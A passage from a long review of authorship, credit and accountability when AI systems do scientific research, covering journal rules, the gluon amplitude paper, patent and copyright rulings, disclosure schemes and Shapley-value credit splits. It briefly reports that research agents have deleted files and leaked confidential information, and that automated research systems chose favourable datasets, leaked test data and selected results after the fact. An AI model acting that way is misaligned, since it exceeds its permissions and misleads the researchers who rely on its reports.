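3. Therefore, an AI system cannot be an author.

The argument is older than ChatGPT. Yampolskiy (2019), in *The sounds of science*, reasoned that co-authorship rewards people and makes them responsible if the work is flawed. An AI system could not benefit from the reward or bear the responsibility, so Yampolskiy saw no sense in listing one as a co-author.

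*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026), a review in *Frontiers in Genetics*, defends the argument at length. It supports the first premise by pointing out that someone has to explain and correct errors after publication, for example if nobody can reproduce the data or a regulator approves a medicine because of a faulty analysis. Pennock's *AI and Responsible Authorship* makes the related point that an author's main job is to authorise a paper as a fair account of the evidence, and that writing the text matters less.

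For the second premise, Resnik and colleagues distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is responsible. To be morally responsible, one must have caused the act, have had a duty concerning it, and be able to make moral choices, which means understanding the duty and being motivated by it. They see too little evidence that current AI systems can make such choices, since nothing shows that these systems have properties such as consciousness, a personal history or a capacity for guilt.

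The second premise is the most disputed part of the argument in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi's position paper for the 2026 ICML conference. The paper acknowledges that some philosophers already attribute a degree of moral agency to AI systems. It defends the premise on practical grounds that do not require a theory of consciousness: an AI system cannot sign a copyright transfer, testify in a misconduct inquiry, suffer professional sanctions or respond to criticism after publication.

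The last of these is doubtful, because a current model can keep answering questions about a paper's weaknesses. But it may know no more about what happened during the project than any other reader of the logs, and its developer may withdraw it a year later. The point about sanctions is stronger. A company can retrain or withdraw a model that fabricates data, but the model has no salary or reputation to lose, so the threat of punishment is no reason to trust its next paper. This holds whether or not the model is conscious.

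Nguyen would also keep authorship with the supervising human, but only until agents develop what Nguyen calls "explanatory agency", the capacity to ask unprompted whether the whole approach is right and to defend the answer. Supervising the coding agent felt to Nguyen like advising a graduate student, except that the agent lacked this capacity. An agent that questioned its own 0.27 factor would have gone some way toward meeting Nguyen's condition. It would be no closer to meeting Resnik and colleagues' condition, because an agent can notice an error without being answerable for it.

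### Many human authors cannot answer for the paper either

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that AI systems cannot take responsibility for papers but argues that many human authors cannot either. In a large medical trial, a statistician may barely understand the hypothesis, and a doctor at one hospital may be unable to comment usefully on the rest of the project. Sometimes nobody, including the lead author, understands both the overall argument and how each part supports it.

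The ICMJE's wording allows a more lenient reading, on which authors need only make sure that somebody investigates any questions. Levy thinks this standard is too weak, because an administrator who had no part in the research could arrange an investigation, perhaps better than the scientists could.

Levy describes three options for journals. They could drop the accountability requirement and grant authorship for any substantial intellectual contribution, in which case some AI systems would already qualify. They could enforce it strictly and move many scientists to a lesser category, "authorship-lite", though some papers would then have no full authors. Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution.

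The third option fits current practice best, and it still excludes AI systems. The statistician can explain and defend the statistics, and can suffer professionally if the statistics turn out to be fraudulent. Levy's objection therefore defeats the claim that every author must answer for the whole paper, but not the narrower first premise that an author must be able to answer for part of it.

Journals make an exception for researchers who died before publication, listing them as authors although they cannot answer questions about the work. Unlike an AI system, which is never accountable, these researchers were accountable while they did the work. Their colleagues can also usually explain it. Still, the exception suggests that authorship is partly a record of who did the work, and that this purpose applies to machines as well as to people.

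### Three duties for human authors

If the AI system cannot answer for its work, the people who use it have to. Resnik and colleagues give them three duties.

- **Oversight.** Researchers should stay involved throughout the project and treat the system as if it were a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, who will make mistakes and need criticism.
- **Disclosure.** They should report what the system did, such as designing or running the experiments, and which model and version they used.
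- **Accountability.** After publication, they should answer questions, share data and code, correct the record and respond to allegations of misconduct.

One objection to the first duty is that constant supervision defeats the purpose of an agent built to work alone. Resnik and colleagues answer that researchers should not sacrifice rigour for efficiency, and cite agents that have deleted files and disclosed confidential information. They accept that some routine work, such as screening molecules, may become highly automated. Their standard suits a laboratory with a few projects but would be very hard to apply to a set as large as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

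### Credit for whoever had the idea

King argues the opposing view, that credit, as distinct from legal responsibility, should go to whoever or whatever supplied the ideas that produced a result.

King's own robot, Adam, shows the appeal of this position. Adam investigated the functions of yeast genes. It represented competing hypotheses in logic, selected experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics, and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through this whole cycle. The 2009 paper that reported the work had only human authors, so readers could not learn from the author list that a machine had chosen between the hypotheses. The machine's role is part of how the knowledge was produced, whoever is accountable for the work.

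Tracing the causes of a result is also difficult because they do not stop at the model. When the physicist Alex Lupsasca got stuck on an equation describing the magnetic fields around pulsars, ChatGPT solved it in 11 minutes by using an identity from an obscure Norwegian mathematics journal of the 1950s, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). As with the old Erdős solutions that GPT-5 found, much of the credit belongs to whoever published the identity. In that case somebody could trace the source. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) asks whether citing the model is enough when hundreds or thousands of hidden contributors may stand behind an answer, including the people who chose its training data.

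Others doubt that having the idea should count for so much. In Cui, Chen and Wang's *AI时代，我们需要什么样的学术规范* (2026), a Chinese newspaper feature on academic norms, the physicist Cao Shuiyan describes asking a model for new directions in the design of tiny optical devices. The model lists five or six within seconds, but on closer analysis, some ignore necessary boundary conditions, some assume unrealistic materials, and some predict a real effect too small to measure. Cao would give credit for originality to whoever made the key scientific judgments and did the substantial creative work, regardless of who first suggested the idea.

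Cao's rule is sensible for suggestions that people then have to test and repair. But under the same rule, a model that both proposes a result and proves it would get much of the credit.

### Four levels of contribution

Caparelli Piochi tries to combine the two positions by refusing AI systems authorship while recording what they contributed. At present, many journals and conferences ask only whether the authors used AI, so correcting grammar and generating the central hypothesis get the same answer. The position paper proposes four levels instead:

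| Level | What the AI does | Example | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Carries out specified computations | AlphaFold predicting a protein's structure | A citation or a mention in the methods section |
| 2. Assistant | Suggests or filters options; a person decides | A language model used for brainstorming | An acknowledgment with details of the model |
| 3. Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments; people validate them | AI co-scientists | A structured statement of the AI's contribution |
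| 4. Autonomous discoverer | Does research from start to finish and originates the core findings | Autonomous laboratories | A mandatory AI contributor section and a statement of human accountability |

Caparelli Piochi regards the step from level 2 to level 3 as the important one because the system's intellectual input becomes substantial at level 3. Under the recommendations, named people would take responsibility for specific parts of the work at levels 3 and 4. The position paper also argues that banning AI authors without offering another form of credit gives researchers a reason to hide what the AI did and take the credit themselves.

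It applies the scheme to two hard cases. In the first, an autonomous system makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. People would get the authorship and the prize, as they do when the crucial observation comes from a telescope. The comparison doesn't settle which people should get them. Nobel Prizes have gone to people who built the instrument, and the 2024 chemistry prize for protein structure prediction went partly to two of AlphaFold's creators. By that precedent, the main credit for an AI's discovery might go to its developers instead of the scientists who used it.

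The second case is a finding whose reasoning nobody can explain. Caparelli Piochi would hold the authors responsible for how they tested the finding, for disclosing the limits of those tests, and for deciding to publish. Mirończuk's test requires authors to be able to defend the claims themselves, which is more than designing the study and approving the final text.

The two standards differ less if the authors keep their claims narrow. Ana and Ben, for example, can defend a claim about their recipe's held-out score, but not yet one about why training on blurred photographs first helps. Under Mirończuk's standard, they could publish the first claim but not the second. That seems right, because a validation protocol supports only the claims it tests.

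### The gluon paper

In February 2026 four physicists and an OpenAI vice-president published a result whose central formula came from a language model. The paper is a good test of these ideas because the human and machine contributions are both large and fairly well documented.

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) is about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate the probability that particles interact in a certain way. Gluons can spin in either of two orientations. When one gluon has the negative orientation and all the others have the positive one, a standard argument implies that the amplitude is zero in the simplest class of calculations. The paper shows that this argument fails if the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, which is possible in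 a mathematical version of spacetime with two dimensions of time.

Three of the physicists, Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara, had suspected that the amplitude need not be zero. Guevara had found an extremely complicated expression for it, which neither the group nor an earlier version of ChatGPT could simplify. Then Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's who had joined OpenAI, invited Strominger to try the company's newest models. According to the Harvard Gazette, neither of them expected a breakthrough.

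OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), written by Lupsasca, describes the next steps. The human authors had worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, and the six-gluon expression had 32 terms. For the special case in which one gluon decays into the others, GPT-5.2 Pro greatly simplified these expressions, reducing the 32 terms to a product of four factors. It then used the pattern to guess a formula for any number of gluons, n, as a product of n − 2 factors, each equal to 1, 0 or −1. An internal OpenAI model arrived at the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing the paper.

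| Work | Who did it | Credit in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting that the amplitude need not vanish | Strominger, Skinner and Guevara | Authorship |
| Calculating cases with up to six gluons | The physicists | Authorship |
| Simplifying those cases | GPT-5.2 Pro, according to OpenAI | None specifically; the authors write "we find" |
| Guessing the general formula | GPT-5.2 Pro | Named in one sentence of the introduction |
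| Proving it | An internal OpenAI model | Mentioned in the same sentence, without a name |
| Checking the result | The physicists | Authorship |

No AI system is an author of this paper. The abstract and acknowledgments do not mention a model, although the authors thank five colleagues for useful discussions. The byline ends with "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI". Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett write in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that Weil signed on behalf of ChatGPT, but the byline names the company. The difference matters because a company, unlike a model, can answer a complaint.

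By King's standard, the models earned a large share of the credit for the formula and its proof, and the physicists earned credit for the question, the small cases and the checks. The sentence in the introduction gives the models roughly that share, apart from the simplification. It is harder to say how much the result depended on the models. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that "maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," but that they might also never have done so.

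The case fits the four levels less neatly, because Caparelli Piochi assumes that autonomy, intellectual contribution and opacity rise together. Here the core formula originated with an AI, as at level 4, but people chose the problem, supplied the examples and validated the answer, as at level 3. Opacity was low, since the physicists could check every step of the proof. Level 3 is the best fit, and it would require a structured statement that identifies the systems and describes how people validated the output and any known limitations. The paper describes the validation well, but a reader cannot identify the model that wrote the proof.

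The paper shows that credit can be separated from authorship. Readers learn from the introduction that a model guessed the formula, and nobody has to pretend that the model can defend it. An AI system that is not named as an author mostly loses the professional reward, which it cannot use because it has no career.

OpenAI does benefit from the reward, and its name is on the byline. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's account describes a personal contribution by Weil to the physics. Microscope makers aren't listed as authors on every paper that uses their microscopes, so supplying the model should not be enough by itself to justify authorship. Adapting a system to the problem, or helping to verify the proof, would be a better reason. The byline at least makes the company's interest in the result obvious.

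### Does asking the question make someone an author?

The four physicists clearly qualify as authors. A person who types a question into an AI system and approves the finished paper it returns is a harder case. This person can promise to answer for the text, but the ICMJE also requires a substantial contribution, and reading a draft and suggesting small changes is not one.

A good question can be a substantial contribution. Strominger and his colleagues found theirs by doubting an argument that most of their field accepted, and they worked out the problem well enough to state it precisely. But somebody who pastes an Erdős problem into a model has only copied a question. Even Erdős, who invented the problems, did not become a co-author whenever someone solved one.

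If the user has not earned authorship and the AI system cannot have it, the paper has no eligible author. Resnik and colleagues see this as a reason to involve people more. They say researchers should take part in important decisions from the beginning. Those who haven't could still audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation.

This advice improves the research when the extra work is a real check. But a conventional author list would still suggest that the auditor made the discovery. A paper could instead name a person who vouches for the result without claiming to have found it, and describe the AI's role separately. Current authorship rules have no such role, because under them whoever answers for a paper should also have contributed to it.

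*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts the ban on AI authors but argues that authorship rules leave out newer kinds of human work, such as overseeing models, designing prompts and setting the constraints on a search. Ben's protected scoring script is this kind of work, and it should count toward authorship because it shaped every result the agent produced.

### Inventors

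The question has come up more directly in patent law, because a patent application must name an inventor, and the right to the patent initially belongs to that person. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler put the question to patent offices in many countries by filing applications that named an AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor of a food container and a flashing beacon.

In the United States, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The court did not decide what happens when a person invents something with an AI system's help. The US Patent and Trademark Office addressed this in February 2024 with guidance that required a person to have contributed significantly to every claim in the patent. Under the guidance, merely presenting a problem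 to an AI system was not enough.

The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Its replacement treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception, which requires a person to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Using AI adds no requirement for someone who has such an idea. A person with a problem but no such idea of its solution still seems to fail the test.

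The UK Supreme Court held in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023) that an inventor must be a natural person, and that owning the AI system DABUS did not give Thaler a right to its inventions. The court noted that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

The European Union has no general law of inventorship. Inventors usually apply to the European Patent Office, a separate organisation to which all EU countries belong. Its Legal Board of Appeal rejected DABUS as an inventor in December 2021 because an inventor must have legal capacity. The board added that it knew of no case law preventing the owner or user of such a device from naming themselves as inventor. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor, but it accepted a form that named Thaler and stated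 that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. In the court's view, a human contribution that significantly influenced the result was enough.

Suppose that training on blurred photographs first were a patentable invention. Neither Ana nor Ben thought of it, so it is doubtful that either conceived it under the American test. In Germany, Ben could argue that he influenced the result significantly by setting up the search. Patent offices generally accept the inventor named on the form, so the question might come up only years later, when a competitor tried to invalidate the patent.

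AI systems could in theory gain legal status, as companies did. Resnik and colleagues doubt that this would soon lead the law to recognise them as inventors. American companies have had legal rights for more than 130 years and can own patents, but the law still does not recognise them as inventors.

### Copyright

Copyright protects how a work expresses ideas, not the ideas themselves. It can cover the text of the gluon paper but not the formula, so it does not determine who discovered the formula.

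Thaler also tried to register copyright in an image in the United States, listing an AI system as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal because the law requires a human author. The office had found that January that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output to make them its author. A person can still have copyright in text they wrote, in creative changes to the output, or in a creative selection and arrangement of it.

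EU copyright law has no general statutory definition of an author, but the Court of Justice has developed a test. It held in *Infopaq* (2009) that a work must be its author's "own intellectual creation", and explained in *Painer* (2011) that this means free and creative choices that reflect the author's personality. A researcher who rewrites an AI draft extensively could meet this test, but one who asks for a paper and accepts the first version probably could not, because few of the choices in the wording are the researcher's.

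Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 takes a different approach. It covers works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work as its author. That might be the user or the developer. In a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court decided that the developer, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen. Lawyers disagree about whether a work without a human author can meet the modern standard of originality, and in December 2024 the government began consulting on whether to abolish the rule.

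| | Patent: what a person must do | Copyright: what a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Conceive the complete invention | Write, arrange or modify the work creatively; prompts alone are generally not enough |
| United Kingdom | Be the actual deviser of the invention, possibly using AI as a tool | Create the work or, under the 1988 rule, make the arrangements for a computer to generate it |
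| European Union | Be a human inventor; in Germany, influence the result significantly | Make free and creative choices that show in the work |

The AI Scientist's workshop papers, whose text nobody edited, would probably have no copyright in the United States, so anyone could reprint them. Under the British rule, somebody might own the copyright for 50 years. In either country, the people who submitted the papers would be responsible to the workshop for their contents.

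## How can the division of work be recorded and credit shared?

If journals keep AI systems off the author list, readers need another way to find out what those systems did. Since 2025, researchers have proposed records ranging from a checklist to an archive of every prompt. Others have tried to divide the credit numerically.

### Statements and checklists

The simplest record is a sentence such as "We used ChatGPT for editing". In *Taxonomy of Delegation* (Pinter and Suchikova, 2025), an interview about a proposed replacement for such statements, Yana Suchikova complains that editors cannot tell from them what the AI did or why it matters.

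Suchikova and three colleagues developed the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, or GAIDeT. It divides a project into stages, such as literature review and data processing, and each stage into tasks, such as translating or writing code. Authors tick the tasks they gave to AI in an online form, which produces a standard paragraph listing those tasks, the tool and its version. Suchikova prefers to list tasks because tools change quickly and because editors can compare tasks across papers and journals. A journal could print the paragraph next to the CRediT roles.

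The form's weak point is its standard wording, which declares that AI did the chosen tasks "under full human oversight". CUNY AI Lab's *AI Use Disclosure*, adapted from the same form, keeps this assurance. Ana and Ben would be signing it even though their agent worked through a weekend. Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT*, a post by the developers, says that authors can edit the paragraph and acknowledges that the taxonomy cannot guarantee verification. But if everyone who uses the form gives the same assurance, readers can't tell from it how carefully a particular team checked the AI's work.

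In September 2026 Robert Braun, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) in Vienna, proposed a framework called CRediT-AI in the journal *Nature*. According to IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, the framework makes AI involvement transparent, specifies where AI shaped people's contributions, and leaves responsibility for scientific claims with human researchers. Specifying where AI shaped people's contributions is useful because "AI helped with data analysis" could mean that a model checked a researcher's analysis or that the researcher glanced at the model's.

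### Names and logs

GAIDeT's standard paragraph makes all the authors responsible and does not identify who checked what. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), a position paper for ICML 2026, proposes "accountability mapping", in which standards would specify who is responsible for verifying each AI contribution. A reader who doubted the AI-written code in a paper with 20 authors would then know whom to ask, but not whether that person had checked the code, or how well.

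Mo also wants research software to log prompts, outputs and decisions automatically, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards what an agent did while trying 10,000 configurations overnight. Luo and colleagues, whom Mo cites, examined two open-source systems for automated research and found favourable choices of dataset, leaks between training and test data, misused metrics and selection of results after the fact. These problems were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them.

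Another reason to keep a log is that memory is unreliable. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. Even an honest author may therefore make mistakes when filling in a form months after the work.

Mo accepts that logs take up storage, raise privacy concerns and add to researchers' paperwork. Suchikova thinks journals should not demand prompts, because prompts often contain unpublished or confidential material. Suchikova adds that even a complete set of prompts cannot reproduce an output without the same model version and settings. The privacy objection is serious, but reproducibility matters less for credit, since a log can still show who suggested an idea first. A team could keep the full log private and publish only the exchanges that decided the result.

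A supervision log is a shorter alternative that lists when a person stepped in and what changed as a result. Nguyen classified the 15 issues in the galaxy project by how much help the agent needed. A GAIDeT paragraph for that project would have listed code generation but would not have shown that the work had stalled until a physicist supplied an idea. Nguyen made the attributions partly from memory, but an independent record supports the most important one. The day before the redesign, Nguyen had asked a different coding agent to organise a related calculation in the same way. Dated records like this are much better evidence of who had an idea than anyone's memory.

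*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which people and AI agents work on shared projects. Each credit record combines the contributor's own declaration with the files they submitted, audits, the resources they used and the collaboration logs. The other evidence could show when a contributor has claimed too much. So far, the team has only demonstrated the platform in a controlled case study in which it generated a paper.

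### Levels and cards for AI mathematics

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, give each result a letter and a number. They work at Google DeepMind, where they built Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. The letter is H for primarily human work, C for a collaboration in which both sides were essential, and A for essentially autonomous work. The number rates mathematical significance:

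- 0: negligible novelty
- 1: minor novelty
- 2: publishable in a respectable journal
- 3: a major advance
- 4: a landmark breakthrough

For example, Feng and colleagues rate a paper on certain constants in arithmetic geometry as A2. Aletheia produced all the mathematics, while people posed the questions and wrote the text. Rating autonomy and significance separately makes it harder to pass off an autonomous but trivial result as a breakthrough. When they wrote, no autonomous result had come close to level 3. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, completed with AI in November, is plainly a 4, but assigning its letter requires an account of who contributed what.

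The letter can leave out a lot of human work. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems, and mathematicians had to sort through the 212 possible solutions it returned. Of the 200 they could judge, 137 were fundamentally flawed and another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Of the remaining 13, four solved all or part of a problem with no known earlier solution. Feng and colleagues gave these four an A because people had only corrected minor inaccuracies, so the grade describes how the proofs were devised but does not cover the work of finding them among the 212.

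The level given to a piece of work also depends on the scale used. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) proposes five levels, L0 to L4, for research in general. A system stays at L2, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", as long as people have to judge whether its results are valid and new. By that rule, the Erdős work would be in the middle of this scale, although it gets the highest letter on DeepMind's.

Feng and colleagues supplement the levels with interaction cards, which list the main exchanges in order. One card covers a paper on networks of points in which some points cannot be occupied at the same time. Its authors first posed an inequality, which Gemini Deep Think proved. They then posed a harder version. Aletheia returned an outline with the crucial ideas, and the authors worked out the details and found simpler proofs. The card shows that the AI supplied the strategy for the harder version and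 people did much of the execution, the reverse of the usual division. For results rated C or A, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the essential new ideas.

A card is still a tidy summary of the interaction it records. The card for a generalised Erdős problem has five steps, although Feng and colleagues write elsewhere that the interaction was too messy to replicate exactly.

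| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | That the authors used AI | What the AI did and how much it mattered |
| GAIDeT | The tasks AI did and the tool | Whose ideas they were and how well anyone checked |
| CRediT-AI | Where AI shaped people's contributions | Independent evidence that the account is right |
| Accountability mapping | Who must verify each AI contribution | Whether that person did so |
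| Supervision log | When people stepped in and what changed | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Autonomy and significance levels | The balance of work and the importance of the result | Failed attempts and the work of selection |
| Interaction card | The key exchanges, in order | Whatever the authors left out |

### A sample record

Ana and Ben could combine the useful parts of these proposals in half a page. Suppose again that their published recipe trains on blurred photographs first.

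| Entry | What Ana and Ben write |
|---|---|
| AI system | A commercial coding agent, with its version and dates of use; it could change only the training script |
| AI's work | Designed and ran 60 training recipes; repaired two crashes |
| Main idea | The agent suggested starting with blurred photographs in recipe 37, without a hint from either author |
| People's decisions | Ana chose the problem and the cheaper runner-up; Ben wrote the scoring script and set aside the held-out test |
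| Checks | Ben read the chosen recipe's code and looked for test photographs in the training data; Ana recomputed the 90.9% |
| Not explained | Why it helps to start with blurred photographs |
| Evidence | All 60 recipes and their scores, published; the full log, on request |

The entries on the main idea and on what remains unexplained are the most informative, and a checklist of tasks would include neither.

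### Which claims can a person vouch for?

In October 2026 Mirończuk objected that even a detailed list of the stages where researchers used AI does not show which claims they can vouch for. The objection depends on a distinction between routine delegation, such as formatting, and cognitive delegation, in which researchers use a model's output in deciding what the paper claims.

The same tick on a form can cover both routine use and cognitive delegation. In routine use, an author may have a model collect possible references, then read each one and search for others. Letting the model decide which sources are credible is cognitive delegation, which Mirończuk allows if the author checks the output in a way that suits the task and can still defend the claims. When one system carries out a project from start to finish, the authors would tick nearly every box, so the forms for different papers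 would look almost the same.

Listing what nobody can explain, as in the sample record, partly meets the objection, but it fails if the authors wrongly believe they understand a result. Mirończuk suggests questioning authors live, without AI help, about their evidence, assumptions and methods, much as in a thesis defence. Nobody has yet tested how well this would work for AI-assisted research. Professor Morgan-Thomas similarly warns in Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?* that disclosure could become a performance unless authors must also defend their claims.

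The objection is right about responsibility, but assigning credit still requires records. Even if Ben learned to explain the blurred-photograph method perfectly, it would still have been the agent's idea, and a log would show this when questioning Ben would not. However, *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that a trace of AI's influence cannot settle who is responsible if a judgment the AI shaped causes harm.

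### How often researchers disclose AI use

Very few papers disclose the use of AI. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu (2026), who found that about 70% of the journals they analysed had a policy on AI, but only about 0.1% of the papers published since 2023 disclosed its use. The share rose from roughly 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. Statistical signs in the text suggested that far more authors were using AI than disclosed it.

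Not all of this gap is rule-breaking, because journals' policies differ and some uses are too minor to need disclosing. Resnik and Hosseini would require disclosure only when AI use is intentional and substantial, such as when it affects a study's conclusions. The figures also end in early 2025, before coding agents were widely used. They count only how often statements appear, so checking the statements' accuracy would require comparing them with logs.

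Suchikova attributes the silence to fear and confusing rules. An experiment by Niszczota and Conway (2023), which Mirończuk also describes, suggests that the fear is reasonable. They asked 402 Americans who were not researchers to judge a scientist who delegated part of a project to a language model or a PhD student. Participants found delegating to the model less morally acceptable than delegating to the student. They also trusted the scientist who used the model less to oversee future projects and expected less accurate work. They were not told how the scientist had checked the output, so a record of the checks might have made a better impression. Editors and reviewers might also react differently.

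Some researchers have the opposite incentive. Feng and colleagues note that mathematicians may overstate AI's part in their work because doing so brings publicity. A record based only on the authors' word could therefore understate or overstate AI's part.

### Dividing 100 points

The best-known method for turning an accurate record of contributions into numerical credit is the Shapley value. If there are two contributors, each gets the average of what they would add by joining the project first and what they would add by joining second.

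Say the finished project is worth 100 points, the human alone would have reached 20, and the AI alone would have reached 0. A human who arrives first adds 20, and one who arrives second raises the total from 0 to 100. The AI adds nothing if it arrives first and 80 if it arrives second. The shares are

human: (20 + 100) ÷ 2 = 60

AI: (0 + 80) ÷ 2 = 40

Now suppose that the AI alone could have reached 60. The human still adds 20 when arriving first, but only 40 when arriving second:

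human: (20 + 40) ÷ 2 = 30

AI: (60 + 80) ÷ 2 = 70

The human did the same work in both cases but lost half the credit, because the human loses one point of credit for every two points the AI could have achieved alone.

The answer therefore depends on what the human would have achieved without the AI, and the AI without the human. Teams rarely test either case, and a researcher who has already seen the solution can't redo the work without that knowledge. Nguyen did not test whether pointing the agent to the right part of the older program would have worked as well as naming the physical effect. Feng and colleagues did repeat some of their work with a different system, Gemini Deep Think. Given the same prompts, it solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly and succeeded on 3 of the 5 research papers. This shows how easily another AI system could have replaced Aletheia,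 but not what the mathematicians would have achieved without either system.

### What a fair formula can and cannot do

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, study credit when there are several ways to reach the same result. They start from the four conditions that make the Shapley value attractive:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A contributor who adds nothing gets nothing.
- Contributors who always add the same amount get the same share.
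- The credit for two results together is the sum of the credit for each.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that any such rule must ignore routes that nobody took. In the example, if the AI could have reached 60 alone, but only by a different method, the split depends on how routes are counted. The human keeps 60% of the credit if the two methods count as separate routes, but gets 30% if they count as one. The conditions do not determine whether different methods count as the same route, so somebody has to decide.

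The same conditions can also reward bad choices. Suppose Ana could write a 10-point analysis herself or use an agent's 100-point analysis that needs nothing from her. The formula gives her 10 points in the first case and none in the second, so if she cares only about credit, she will choose the worse analysis. She would get even more credit by using the agent's analysis without disclosing it, which is another reason not to rely on authors' declarations.

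Doron-Arad and Mossel show that a rule would avoid this if it divided the total equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route. Ana would then get 5 points for her own analysis and 50 for choosing the agent's, but the agent would also get half the credit for an analysis it had nothing to do with. They compare this rule to citations and acknowledgments, which recognise relevant work without putting a number on it. That is a good argument for giving credit through the written record itself and calculating shares only when somebody has to divide money.

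### Credit by volume or by irreplaceability

A simpler way to share credit is by volume, meaning hours, lines of code or the number of tasks completed. Another is by irreplaceability, meaning how much the project would have lost without each contributor. Suppose that the agent in the 100-point example worked 95 of the project's 100 hours. The human's share of the credit would then be:

| Method | If the AI alone could reach 0 | If the AI alone could reach 60 |
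|---|---|---|
| Volume, in hours | 5% | 5% |
| Irreplaceability | 56% | 33% |
| Shapley value | 60% | 30% |

In the first column, the result would lose 100 points without the human and 80 without the AI. These losses add up to 180 because the 80 points that needed both are counted twice, so the table scales the losses to total 100%. The Shapley value avoids this double counting by also including what each could do alone.

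Volume is the only one of the three that anybody can read directly from a log and that does not change when the AI becomes more capable of working alone. But it rewards time spent in a dead end, as in Nguyen's project. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests a more refined method, logging each time an agent builds on an earlier idea. An algorithm like PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links to them, could then identify the most useful ideas. It would reward widely used ideas, even if anybody could have supplied them.

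Irreplaceability is closer to what people usually mean by an important contribution, but it is harder to judge. DeepMind's H level relies partly on it, since AI contributions count as minor if the human authors could have supplied them. Feng and colleagues gave an H to a paper on algorithms for making decisions under uncertainty, although Aletheia's argument produced a better bound than any human or other AI attempt. The mathematicians already had a weaker bound that was good enough for the algorithm, so Aletheia was replaceable unless the paper needed the best bound, in which case it may have been irreplaceable. Feng and colleagues would also give an H when an AI merely inspires the key idea, even if the research might never have happened without that inspiration.

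These shares should not also be used to assign blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) notes that methods based on the Shapley value tend to blame the largest contributors too much, and proposes also considering what each party could be expected to know.

### How people assign credit

People do not seem to follow any one of these methods. *When No One Owns the Judgment* reports studies finding that people assign credit by the type and amount of the AI's contribution and by who took the initiative. Amount is a measure of volume, but initiative is separate from both volume and irreplaceability. Judged by initiative, an agent that suggested blurred photographs unprompted would get more credit than one Ana had asked to try them.

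*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) asked participants how much authorship of AI-generated images belonged to the user, the model, the company that developed it and the people who contributed training data. Participants attributed the least to the company. Those who had both made images and judged images made by others attributed more authorship to the other users than to themselves. This is mildly encouraging for credit records that authors fill in, since these users did not exaggerate their own part. But their careers did not depend on their answers, and people may judge the authorship of an image very differently from that of a proof.

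## Who answers for errors and harm when AI runs the research?

Records of who did what also matter when a project goes wrong, but blame follows different rules from credit. The usual rule is that human researchers remain accountable for scientific results, as Di Bella, Bürger and colleagues write in *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2025), a report on a workshop for physicists in Germany. That rule was easy to accept when software did what a programmer had written, but it is harder to apply when an agent has made thousands of decisions that nobody watched.

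### When nobody had enough control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from a condition most people accept, that we can fairly hold someone responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.

Ordinary machines fit this condition well. The operator knows what the machine is supposed to do and answers for the results as long as it does that. If a defect makes it do something else, the manufacturer answers for the results. For example, someone who burns down a house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

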